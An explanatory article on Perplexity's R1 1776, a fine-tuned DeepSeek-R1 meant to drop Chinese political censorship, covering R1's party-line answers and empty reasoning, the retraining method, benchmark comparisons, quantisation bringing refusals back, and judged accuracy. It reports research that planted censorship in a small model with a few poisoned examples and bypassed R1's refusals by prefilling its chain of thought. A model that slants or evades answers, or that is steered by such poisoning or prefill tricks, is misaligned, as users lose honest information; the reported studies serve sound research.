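# R1 1776: Perplexity's removal of political censorship from DeepSeek-R1 and its effect on reasoning

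## What did Perplexity change in DeepSeek-R1, and why?

R1 1776 is a language model that Perplexity, an American AI search company, released in February 2025. It is a modified copy of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Perplexity trained it further so that it would answer questions on topics that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) censors, and said that this did not reduce the model's ability in mathematics and reasoning. The name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

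DeepSeek had released R1 a month earlier, in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes a chain of thought before it answers, trying an approach, checking it and often starting again. According to DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company began with a base model of 671 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). It gave the model problems with checkable answers, sampled 16 attempts at each, and adjusted the weights to make the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. A second reward, for format, trained the model to put its chain of thought between a pair of "think" tags, where users can read it and where R1's censorship is easiest to see.

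DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and any modification (DeepInfra, *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B*). It withheld the training data and the full training recipe (Fortune, 2025), so outsiders could not remove the examples behind a behaviour they disliked and retrain the model. The practical option was to train the finished model further, which is what Perplexity did.

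### What Chinese rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Measures forbid content that incites separatism or subversion, or that harms the nation's image. Services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to that public.

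As written, the Measures apply to DeepSeek's chatbot, not to model weights downloaded abroad. But if a company trains a model to comply with the rules in China and then publishes the same weights, people who download them get the censorship too. This is probably what happened with R1, though the Measures alone are not enough to prove it.

A more detailed national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. That was too late to explain R1, but the standard grew out of a technical document of February 2024, and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. The model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or are obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and it must answer all others.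 Refusing every awkward question would break that last requirement, but replying with the government's own position presumably would not.

### How R1 censors

Replies of that second sort are far more common in R1, even when people run it on their own machines with no filter from DeepSeek. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. On an ordinary question, R1 writes out its reasoning between its think tags. On a sensitive question about China, it typically leaves the tags empty and gives a party-line answer or a refusal. When asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 offered no history, but called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times" and predicted reunification under the Communist Party. When asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it apologised and said it could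 not answer.

Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. Of the replies, 97.3% were party-line answers and 2.7% were refusals, so a test that counted only refusals would miss nearly all of the censorship.

The researchers defined 96 categories of sensitive subject using 1,965 articles that China Digital Times, an independent media organisation, had archived after they were deleted from the Chinese internet. Most of the questions came from Reddit and Twitter, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote some of the others. To isolate political censorship from the harm refusals that most developers build in, the researchers discarded every prompt that any of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe. An existing collection of 1,156 CCP-related prompts had not separated the two, since OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of it. Finally, the researchers kept only the prompts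 that R1 censored, so the set shows what form the censorship takes but not how often it occurs.

To measure how often R1 censored its answers, the researchers wrote 30 new questions in each category. R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the 96 categories, and more than 90% in 86 of them. The lowest rate was two thirds, for questions about the Great Leap Forward. When the researchers translated the 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. They found no censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate sensitive articles. Direct questions on sensitive subjects seem to trigger censorship more than sensitive words alone.

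R1 shows other signs of censorship besides an empty chain of thought. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined R1's replies on 99 topics that Chinese censors often target, and found that the chain of thought nearly always contained more of the sensitive keywords than the final answer. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read R1's answers to 32 political prompts in Chinese. They found no refusals, but 78% of the answers contained propaganda framing and 34% contained factual errors.

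### Why Perplexity wanted it changed

Perplexity runs a question-answering service and wanted to use R1 in it. In the announcement, which eWeek quotes, the company said it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". It gave the example of asking how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 restated China's claim to the island and made no forecast. The modified model wrote a financial analysis, which covered the risk that China might retaliate against American firms with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

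The example is well chosen because the person asking wants an investment analysis and has no particular interest in Chinese politics. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* makes the same point, that censorship which looks like a niche matter can spoil R1 for work in finance. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, gave plainer examples in a LinkedIn post, including "Who is Xi Jinping?" and a question about China's form of government. Jon Keegan of Sherwood News quotes the post in *Perplexity claims to have purged Chinese censorship and propaganda* and cautions that tests on well-known subjects such as Tiananmen Square cannot reveal what else the model might slant.

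### How Perplexity retrained the model

Human experts identified about 300 topics that the CCP censors, according to Perplexity's description of the process, reproduced by Neowin. Perplexity used these topics to develop a multilingual classifier that estimates whether a prompt concerns one of them. It then searched user prompts and kept those the classifier picked out with high confidence. It used only prompts from users who had explicitly agreed to their use in training, and removed any that contained personal information. This left 40,000 prompts in several languages.

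Press accounts disagree about what these prompts were. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* says they had already triggered censored responses, while eWeek says Perplexity designed them to do so. Perplexity itself says only that the prompts triggered the classifier. If the classifier went by topic, as that wording suggests, it would also have flagged questions that R1 already answered properly, so an unknown share of the 40,000 would not have been cases of censorship.

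Next, Perplexity needed a new answer for each prompt, which it described as one of the hardest parts of the project. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each answer had to be factual and come with a chain of thought that resembled R1's usual reasoning. Perplexity then fine-tuned R1 on the pairs of prompts and answers using Nvidia's NeMo 2.0 training framework, according to TestingCatalog.

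Fine-tuning of this kind rewards imitation. For a prompt x and a written response y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the standard method adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which means making each token of the written response more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Here y would include the chain of thought as well as the final answer. Nothing in the procedure locates a censorship mechanism inside R1 and cuts it out. It trains a different response to the same kind of question and relies on the model to generalise from 40,000 examples.

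The chains of thought in Perplexity's training data were probably essential. R1's censored replies skip the reasoning, and training on bare answers could have reinforced this. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in a few censored answers about Taiwan that contained no reasoning. Thirty such answers were enough to make the model censor 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. As they added more, the model also began to leave out its chain of thought on questions in biology, chemistry and physics, though its benchmark scores largely held up. These results suggest that training R1 on 40,000 answers without reasoning would have been a serious risk, even though it is a much larger model.

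The biggest gap in the public record is the source of the answers and reasoning chains, which Perplexity did not disclose, as The Decoder noted. Experts may have written them, or another language model may have generated them, in which case R1 1776 could have picked up that model's errors and slant. The training data is not public either. A user asked for it on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights (Jefeng, in *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?*), and a day later the thread had plenty of approving reactions but no reply. Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card does not list the 300 topics or the languages. It also does not say whether the company mixed in ordinary mathematics and coding problems, a common way to protect a model's other skills during fine-tuning. Outsiders can therefore test the model but cannot repeat its training or trace a bad answer to its source.

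### Two sizes, and what became of them

Perplexity published two models under the R1 1776 name. The full-size model, R1 1776, has all 671 billion parameters of the original. Perplexity built the smaller one, R1 1776 70B, on a DeepSeek model about a tenth of that size. DeepSeek had made that model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 800,000 samples prepared with R1. This technique, called distillation, passes some of a large model's skill to a smaller one. Because the two Perplexity models started from different networks, a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

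It is unclear how much DeepSeek's smaller 70B model was censored before Perplexity retrained it. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* model card reports a "China censorship" rate of 80.53% before retraining and 0.2% after. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts through the same DeepSeek model and found censorship in 0.15%. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Perplexity counted evasive and "overly sanitized" replies while Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock answers. That hardly seems enough to explain such a large difference, and nobody can settle the question without Perplexity's prompts. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's 70B sometimes refuses by ending its reasoning as soon as it starts, which the paper calls "thought suppression". But its method searches specifically for forbidden topics, so it shows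 that the behaviour exists, not that it is common.

Perplexity announced R1 1776 on 18 February 2025. It released the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence and offered the model to developers through Sonar, its paid API. According to the model card, R1 1776 matched R1 on reasoning benchmarks and engaged fully with sensitive topics. At one point, Hugging Face counted 57,030 downloads of the full model in a month. It also listed 12 quantised versions, which store the weights with fewer bits to reduce memory use.

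By 2026 the hosted versions were gone. In August, Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776 Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, a page that compares companies serving the model, listed none. In November, the *R1 1776* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, still described the model and linked to its weights but showed no price or provider. The same page described another Perplexity product, Sonar Reasoning Pro, as powered by DeepSeek R1, and did not mention the 1776 version. Anyone with the hardware can still download and run R1 1776. Perplexity published it at 16 bits per parameter, so the weights alone take up about 1.3 terabytes.

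## Did the model reason as well afterwards?

R1 1776 seems to have reasoned about as well as DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and logic in English. There is some evidence that it got worse at mathematics in Chinese, and weaker evidence that it got worse at coding. Perplexity published no separate scores for either. The most alarming result, a collapse on long logic puzzles, was caused by a fault in Perplexity's servers, not by the retraining.

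### Perplexity's own evaluation

Perplexity wrote that R1 1776 performed "on par with the base R1 model" on several benchmarks, and concluded that removing the censorship had "no impact on its core reasoning capabilities". Its evidence was a single chart. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the chart covers some unspecified internal tests and four public ones:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects
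- DROP, questions about a passage of text that often require counting or arithmetic
- MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems
- AIME 2024, 30 problems from a difficult American high-school contest

The two models scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other on every benchmark except AIME, where the article gives 79.8% for R1 1776 and 80.96% for R1.

Those two AIME scores may be swapped. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 79.8% for R1, the same score the article gives R1 1776. Perplexity seems to have used DeepSeek's published scores when it could. In its table for the smaller R1 1776 70B, it marked the original model's MMLU and DROP scores as its own measurements because DeepSeek had not reported them. If Perplexity also used DeepSeek's published score for the full-size R1, then R1 1776 scored 1.16 points higher than R1 on AIME, and the chart compares scores from two different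 testers.

Perplexity did not say how many times it ran each test, what settings it used or how large the margin of error was. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* gives such details for R1, including 64 responses to each question and a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next token).

The table for R1 1776 70B also shows tiny differences. AIME stayed at 70%, MATH-500 went from 94.5% to 94.8%, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, went from 65.2% to 65.05%. The largest change was a gain of 0.76 points on Perplexity's internal tests. Naseh and colleagues also state that R1 1776 kept R1's reasoning performance, but they ran no reasoning benchmark on it.

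### What a short test can detect

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving each question in a test of n questions. Its score will vary by luck, and the typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.8 and n = 30, as on AIME, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points. When two models each take the test once, both scores have this error, so the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times as large, or 10.3 points. A common threshold for taking a gap seriously is two standard errors, here about 20 points, because luck alone produces a larger gap about one time in 20. A real loss of 10 points would usually produce a gap below that threshold, so it could not be distinguished from luck.

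The scores of 79.8% and 80.96% must come from repeated runs, because a single run of 30 questions can only give a multiple of 3.33%. Repeating the test averages out the luck of individual attempts, but the 30 questions may still happen to suit one model better. The gap of 1.16 points is about a third of one question.

MATH-500 is more informative. A score of 97% has a standard error of 0.8 points, so near-identical scores make a loss of more than two or three points unlikely. LangDB, a site that lists models and their scores, gives R1 1776 a lower score of 95.4%, while DeepSeek reports 97.3% for R1. This gap is weak evidence of a decline because it is only about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, and the two scores probably come from different test set-ups.

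The bigger problem with MATH-500 is that R1 gets nearly every question right. A test this easy could miss a weakness that only appears when the model has to reason for a long time.

### The collapse on lineage-bench

A community benchmark, *lineage-bench* by the GitHub user fairydreaming, seemed to show that kind of weakness. It gives a model a list of family relationships and asks how two of the people are related. For example, if Joseph is George's ancestor, Henry is George's descendant and Thomas is Joseph's ancestor, then Thomas is Henry's ancestor. The model chooses among five answers, the last of which, "none of the above", is never correct. Problems with more people are harder, and a normal run has 200 problems at each of four sizes, from 8 people to 64.

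In February 2025, Hugging Face user sszymczyk reported in *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1* that R1 1776 matched R1 on the small problems but scored far lower on the large ones. The table shows those scores and the results of a later retest.

| People in the problem | R1 | R1 1776, first run | R1 1776, retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.965 |
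| 16 | 0.980 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 32 | 0.945 | 0.675 | 0.935 |
| 64 | 0.780 | 0.205 | 0.850 |
| Mean | 0.917 | 0.709 | 0.934 |

On the 64-person problems, R1 1776 got 41 of 200 right in the first run, about what it would get by guessing at random among the five answers. The gap between it and R1 is 14 standard errors on these problems and 7 on the 32-person problems, both too large to be due to chance.

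A Perplexity employee replied that the benchmark had probably been run incorrectly, with a token limit that cut R1 1776 off before it finished. But sszymczyk had set the limit at 16,384 tokens and saw no output longer than 10,000. The chains of thought also began normally but then developed errors. Capital letters appeared in the middle of sentences, and some chains had spaces missing between words or added inside them. English names had accents, and "ancestor" became "ancesotr". The text became harder to follow as the reasoning went on, which would explain why the model still did well on short problems.

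When sszymczyk reproduced the garbling in Perplexity's online playground, the employee investigated and confirmed a fault in the company's serving, but did not say in the thread what it was. The employee then ran the 64-person problems on a local copy of the model known to be working, and it scored 0.775.

This test was much smaller than the original. The command that the employee posted specified 10 problems for each of the four valid answers, or 40 in all, and the model solved 31 of them (0.775). The standard error is 6.6 points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. That range is far enough above 0.205 to show that the retraining had not caused the collapse, but it is too wide to show that R1 1776 was as good as R1, even though their scores, 0.775 and 0.780, are almost the same.

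The better evidence is the full retest, which sszymczyk ran after Perplexity had repaired its servers and supplied free credits to pay for it. R1 1776 now came first in the benchmark's table with a mean of 0.934, ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 0.921 and R1 at 0.917. Its lead over R1 is only 1.3 standard errors, and its seven-point lead on the 64-person problems is 1.8, so there is no good reason to think that the retraining improved the model. But the retest does limit how much worse it could have become. The 95% range for the difference in means runs from a loss of about one point to a gain of about four. (This treats the two runs as independent. If both models answered the same problems, as seems likely, the true range is probably somewhat narrower.)

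Later, sszymczyk tried both models on problems involving 128 people and found "almost no difference", but gave no scores in the thread. The Perplexity employee attributed any remaining differences to noise and said the company had done no significant tuning for reasoning and had "just tried to maintain original performance".

The episode supports Perplexity's claim, at least for this type of puzzle. It also shows that testing a model through an API tests the company's servers too. For some time after the release, people who paid for R1 1776 through Perplexity's API could get much worse reasoning than the weights were capable of.

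### Microsoft's comparison

Microsoft published a broader comparison in April 2025, when it released MAI-DS-R1, its own retrained version of R1 (GitHub, 2025). Microsoft wanted MAI-DS-R1 to answer the questions that R1 censored and to refuse harmful requests more often. R1 1776 was its obvious rival, so Microsoft had an interest in making it look worse. In its summary, Microsoft called MAI-DS-R1 "slightly better than R1-1776" on general knowledge and reasoning, and reported that R1 1776 had "a significant regression" on grade-school mathematics in Chinese.

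The full scores are in Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* model card. These are the results for mathematics and coding, together with the overall MMLU score:

| Test | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.867 | 0.863 | 0.870 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.949 |
| MATH | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.843 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| MGSM, English | 0.972 | 0.968 | 0.976 |
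| MGSM, Chinese | 0.880 | 0.796 | 0.900 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 0.866 | 0.841 | 0.860 |
| LiveCodeBench, 8,000-token limit | 0.531 | 0.484 | 0.632 |
| LiveCodeBench, code completion | 0.260 | 0.200 | 0.540 |
| LiveCodeBench, code generation | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.692 |
| MBPP (coding) | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.911 |

The three identical AIME scores are partly a coincidence, so they are weaker evidence of parity than they appear. Microsoft ran the 30 questions twice, and each model got 44 of the 60 attempts right. Even with two runs, each score has a standard error of nearly six percentage points.

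MGSM is a set of 250 grade-school math problems that researchers translated from English into other languages. In Chinese, R1 solved 220 of them and R1 1776 solved 199. The gap of 8.4 points is about 2.6 standard errors. On a single test, a gap that unusual would arise by chance roughly one time in 100. However, Microsoft reported 17 tests, not counting the breakdown of MMLU by subject, and this was the largest gap. The probability of at least one gap this unusual arising by chance in 17 tests is about 16%. But Perplexity retrained the model on questions about China in several languages, so Chinese is where one would expect side effects. The regression is probably real, but a repeat of the test might not show it.

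R1 1776 solved 242 of the same 250 problems in English, one fewer than R1, so its problem in Chinese was probably not arithmetic. It may have had more trouble reading the Chinese questions or reasoning in Chinese, or it may have written its answers in a form that Microsoft's grading software did not recognise. In a separate test of harmful requests, Microsoft failed to parse 20 of R1 1776's answers and only 4 of R1's, which suggests that answer format may have been the problem. A fault in the way the model was hosted is also possible, since Microsoft did not say whether it ran its own copy of R1 1776 or used Perplexity's API.

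The regression also does not seem to be an unavoidable result of removing the censorship. Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1 on about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where R1 had shown bias, plus 110,000 safety examples. In total, that is more than ten times the number of prompts Perplexity used, yet MAI-DS-R1 scored 0.900 on Chinese MGSM, slightly above R1.

R1 1776 also scored below R1 on all five of Microsoft's coding tests, by an average of 3.7 points, though Microsoft does not mention this in its summary. None of the public benchmarks in Perplexity's chart tests coding. The individual gaps are small enough to be due to chance. On HumanEval, for example, the difference is four problems out of 164. The tests may also have measured more than coding ability. MAI-DS-R1 more than doubled R1's score on code completion, although Microsoft had trained it on political and safety prompts, so the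 score must depend heavily on something else, perhaps the format of the answers. On the first LiveCodeBench test, Microsoft capped the output at 8,000 tokens, which penalises a model that needs more tokens to reach the right answer. DeepSeek reported a LiveCodeBench score of 65.9% for R1, compared with Microsoft's 53.1%.

Across all 17 tests, R1 1776 scored lower than R1 on 12, higher on three and the same on two. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. Some of the tests overlap, so this figure overstates the evidence. The results still point to a small general decline, usually of less than a point on general knowledge and perhaps a few points on coding.

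### Why reasoning might survive

As far as Perplexity has disclosed, its training examples all concerned politically sensitive topics. They didn't directly train the model to solve equations differently, but a model uses many of the same weights for politics and mathematics, so training on one can disturb the other.

How much fine-tuning disturbs a model's reasoning depends partly on how improbable the new answers were under the original model. In standard fine-tuning, the upward push on each target token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. If Perplexity's chains of thought resembled R1's usual reasoning, most of their tokens would already have been fairly probable. The strongest pushes would have come at the points where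 R1 would normally have closed its empty think tags and given the Chinese government's official position.

An experiment by Naseh and colleagues suggests that R1's censorship depends heavily on those first few tokens. Without changing the weights, they started R1's chain of thought with "Okay, the user is asking" and repeated the phrase if R1 still did not reason. This produced a full chain of thought and an answer for 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. So R1 could already reason about these subjects, and Perplexity had to make it use that ability, which is a smaller change than teaching it something new.

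The same researchers also tested the reverse change, adding censorship about Taiwan to the small Qwen model. They mixed up to 30 censored answers into its training data, but ten were enough to make it censor its answers to 82% of the test questions about Taiwan, or 98.5% when all ten were the same stock refusal.

The benchmark scores barely changed. AIME was 0.167 for the version with no censored answers and 0.200 for the version with 30, a difference of one question. GPQA rose from 0.419 to 0.434. MATH-500 fell from 0.846 to 0.812, but this is a difference of 1.4 standard errors, and the version with a single censored answer scored 0.810. If censored answers had caused the drop, 30 of them should have lowered the score more than one did.

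The comparison with R1 1776 is loose. Qwen is about a hundredth of R1's size, and adding censorship may not affect a model in the same way as removing it. More importantly, at least 97% of Qwen's training examples were ordinary reasoning problems, which would have helped to protect its skills. Perplexity may not have included any such problems in its training.

The benchmark scores also did not reflect Qwen's growing tendency to skip its chain of thought on unrelated science questions. A retrained model can therefore keep its scores while reaching its answers differently. Perplexity and Microsoft published only scores for R1 1776's reasoning, not how often it skipped its chain of thought or how long it reasoned compared with R1.

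## Did the censorship go, and were the new answers accurate?

In English, R1 1776 answers almost every question that DeepSeek-R1 censored. It did less well in Chinese in one test from March 2025, possibly because Perplexity was then serving a quantised version. There is less evidence about whether the new answers are accurate. In the main comparison, the language models used as judges usually preferred the original R1's answers to the same questions.

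### Perplexity's own test

Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 test questions on sensitive subjects in several languages. Human annotators and LLM judges (language models that grade other models' answers) then estimated how often each model evaded a question or sanitised its answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the resulting chart shows censorship in none of R1 1776's answers and about 85% of R1's. The rate was 73% for DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek's general-purpose model), 5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0% for GPT-4o.

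A model that shows no censorship in a test may still censor a small fraction of its answers. If that fraction is r, the chance of seeing no cases among n answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% once r exceeds about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 questions. So if the graders were right, R1 1776 censored very little on questions of this kind.

It is hard to know what kind of test Perplexity ran, because the company did not publish the questions, name the languages or give a result for each language. It also did not say how many answers people graded and how many LLM judges graded. Perplexity had trained the model on about 300 topics and presumably drew the test from the same list. If so, any subject its experts overlooked would be missing from both the training and the test.

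### Tests by outsiders

Naseh and colleagues used Perplexity's API to send R1 1776 the 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored, and found no censorship in any reply. By the same arithmetic, the true rate on such prompts is probably below 0.03%. They looked for refusals, party-line answers given without reasoning, and replies in which the model reasoned at length and then declined to answer. They would not have caught a reply in which the model reasoned normally and then slanted the facts. They had also tested R1 in Chinese, Korean and Farsi, but they report no such test of R1 1776.

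In April 2025, Microsoft ran a test that covered more languages. It gave R1 1776 and its own MAI-DS-R1 about 3,300 prompts, in 11 languages, that R1 had blocked, and each model answered 99.3% of them. (The model card says that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked" 99.3%, but this must be a slip, because the measure is the share of blocked prompts that a model now answers.) Microsoft also scored the answers on a 0 to 4 scale of its own design, which measures whether they addressed the question but not whether they were true, and MAI-DS-R1 scored higher.

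The one clearly bad result comes from a test by a developer known as xlr8harder, reported in TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. The developer gave several models 50 requests for text critical of the Chinese government, such as an essay on censorship under the Great Firewall, China's national internet filter. R1 1776 refused "a high number" of the requests in Chinese. TechCrunch does not give the number, or say how xlr8harder used the model or which size it was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated the requests, and xlr8harder could not check the translations.

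This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's result. R1 1776 failed on only about 23 of Microsoft's prompts across all 11 languages. If Chinese had an equal share of the prompts, about 300, the model would have failed on less than 8% of them even if every failure was in Chinese. Requests for critical essays may be harder than Microsoft's prompts. The two testers may also have used different versions of the model.

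### What quantisation did

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, by Can Rager and colleagues, reports a large difference between versions of the smaller model, R1 1776 70B. Perplexity published this model at 16 bits per weight, whereas an 8-bit version rounds each weight to one of at most 256 values.

The researchers used an automated crawler to collect subjects that a model might refuse to discuss. The crawler had the model write six requests about each subject, then tested them. It counted a subject as refused if the model refused at least half the time, and a language model then sorted the refused subjects into groups. The 8-bit version of R1 1776 70B refused ten groups of China-related subjects, including human rights, the Chinese political system and the COVID-19 pandemic, while the 16-bit version refused none of them. The difference appeared in both English and Chinese.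 Asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit version left its chain of thought empty and apologised, as R1 does, while the 16-bit version described the protests.

Rager and colleagues did not establish why rounding had this effect, but a small example suggests a reason. Suppose the permitted values are 0.002 apart. If retraining moved a weight from 0.0503 to 0.0507, both numbers round to 0.050 and the change disappears. If it moved a weight from 0.0508 to 0.0512, the rounded value goes from 0.050 to 0.052, a change five times as large as the original. Rounding therefore replaces many small adjustments with fewer, cruder ones. If the original adjustments were only just enough to make the model answer, rounding could make it refuse again.

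Refusals could only have come back if DeepSeek's own 70B model had them originally. Naseh and colleagues found almost none, but Rager and colleagues found that it refused a wide range of China-related subjects. The 8-bit version's behaviour and Perplexity's own high estimate both fit Rager and colleagues' finding better.

The problem also affected Perplexity's customers. Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship from the company's API, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API ran a quantised version of the model, although the company had evaluated the unquantised one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The paper does not specify which model size the API served, or whether the problem was connected to the fault that garbled long chains of thought.

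The published tests therefore cover several different things under one name:

| Tester | Model | Access | Language | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Full size | In-house | Several, not named | February 2025 | No censorship in over 1,000 answers |
| xlr8harder, via TechCrunch | Not stated | Not stated | Chinese | March 2025 | Refused many of 50 requests |
| Microsoft | Full size | Not stated | 11 languages | April 2025 | Answered 99.3% of 3,300 prompts |
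| Rager and colleagues | 70B, 8-bit | Open weights | English and Chinese | May 2025 | Refused ten groups of subjects |
| Rager and colleagues | 70B, 16-bit | Open weights | English and Chinese | May 2025 | Refused none of the ten |
| Naseh and colleagues | Full size | Perplexity's API | English | May 2025 | Censored none of 10,030 prompts |

Quantisation could explain the refusals that xlr8harder saw, but this is an inference. TechCrunch's article appeared on 20 March, nearly three weeks before the fix, so a tester who used Perplexity's API would probably have reached the quantised version. Naseh and colleagues do not date their API queries, but their paper cites web pages viewed on 23 April, so they may have used the repaired service. One weakness of the explanation is that the 8-bit 70B model also refused in English, whereas the report on xlr8harder's test singles out Chinese. Perhaps the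 retraining was less robust in Chinese, and rounding undid it there first. Running the 50 requests on the unquantised weights could test whether quantisation caused the refusals.

The developer had a different theory, that political writing in Chinese is more heavily censored, so a model learns from less critical text in that language, and training it to answer freely in English may not carry over to Chinese. Experts whom TechCrunch consulted found this plausible, and it is consistent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also complying less often in Chinese.

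Language alone probably doesn't explain any refusals that remain in R1 1776. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. In Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time and GPT-4o never did. Models generally refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much smaller than that between Chinese and non-Chinese models. If GPT-4o can learn from Chinese text without learning to refuse, any refusals left in R1 1776 are more likely to come from DeepSeek's training than from the language itself.

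### Were the answers accurate?

Perplexity describes the information R1 1776 gives as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but it tested for evasion and sanitising and published no separate score for accuracy. Naseh and colleagues did look at accuracy. They had obtained uncensored answers from the original R1, so they had two answers to each question from closely related models.

They sampled 600 prompts, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and a set written by GPT-4o, and had two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, judge which answer in each pair was more factually accurate. The original R1's answer won 62.5% of the time with o3 as judge and 58.2% with GPT-4.1. In a third comparison, GPT-4.1 judged which answer was closer to one from OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and picked the original R1's 69.8% of the time. With 600 pairs, the standard error is about two percentage points, so luck in the choice of prompts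 doesn't explain any of these majorities.

The percentages, however, measure how often the judge preferred a model's answers, not how often those answers were correct. R1 could score 62.5% by giving better answers on 62.5% of the prompts and worse ones on the rest. It could also get that score if the two models were equally accurate on three quarters of the prompts, the judge split those evenly, and R1's answers were better on the remaining quarter (37.5% + 25% = 62.5%). In either case, both models could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

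The researchers report no human check of the verdicts. Both judges came from the same company, so they may share blind spots about Chinese politics. The answers may also have been labeled with the names of their models, since the one GPT-4.1 explanation in the paper calls them "DeepSeek" and "Perplexity".

That explanation concerns at least one real error in R1 1776's answer to a question about Qin Yongmin, a Chinese dissident. The model described him as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to GPT-4.1, he was neither. His activism began with the Democracy Wall Movement of the late 1970s, and he signed Charter 08 but did not write it. R1 got these points right.

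R1 1776 seems to have filled in a lesser-known dissident's life with the most famous events in the history of Chinese dissent. One might expect this mistake from a model that has learned to answer every sensitive question fully, even when it knows little. A single example cannot show how common such mistakes are. R1 1776's answers also came through Perplexity's API, so a serving fault could have contributed if the researchers collected them before the repair. Still, two judges preferred the original by a clear margin, which is a reason to doubt that the retraining made R1 more accurate than it could already be.

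### The objection that one slant replaced another

Some people objected to the whole project. On the model's Hugging Face page, lzh7522 complained in *Ethical issue(s)* that Perplexity had collected data only on topics censored in China, and so had produced a model biased towards a different political view. Another user, FICON-Team, wrote in *R1-1776 is a model that exhibits more bias against China* that the model was more hostile to China than ChatGPT. A blog post, *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025), accused Perplexity of replacing "one form of censorship with another".

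R1 1776 will discuss Tiananmen Square, which R1 refused to do, so "censorship" seems the wrong word for Perplexity's change. Someone who distrusts the answer can argue with it, check it or ask for the Chinese government's version. An account of the crackdown also isn't slanted just because that government dislikes it.

The critics' complaint about slant is harder to dismiss. Training on forty thousand examples about subjects that embarrass the Chinese government could make a model harsher about that government in general, and outsiders can't check the tone of the answers because Perplexity has not published them. But the critics offer no measurements, so for now their complaint is only a reasonable suspicion.

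Naseh and colleagues thought their comparison with o3-mini-high pointed to some remaining bias in R1 1776. But the comparison measures only how much the two models' answers differ. An R1 1776 answer might differ because it is more or less hostile to Beijing, or because it contains mistakes like those about Qin Yongmin.

The reference model is not perfectly neutral either. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked R1 and o3-mini-high 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. R1's answers contained propaganda in Chinese but almost none in English, and o3-mini-high's Chinese answers also contained some.

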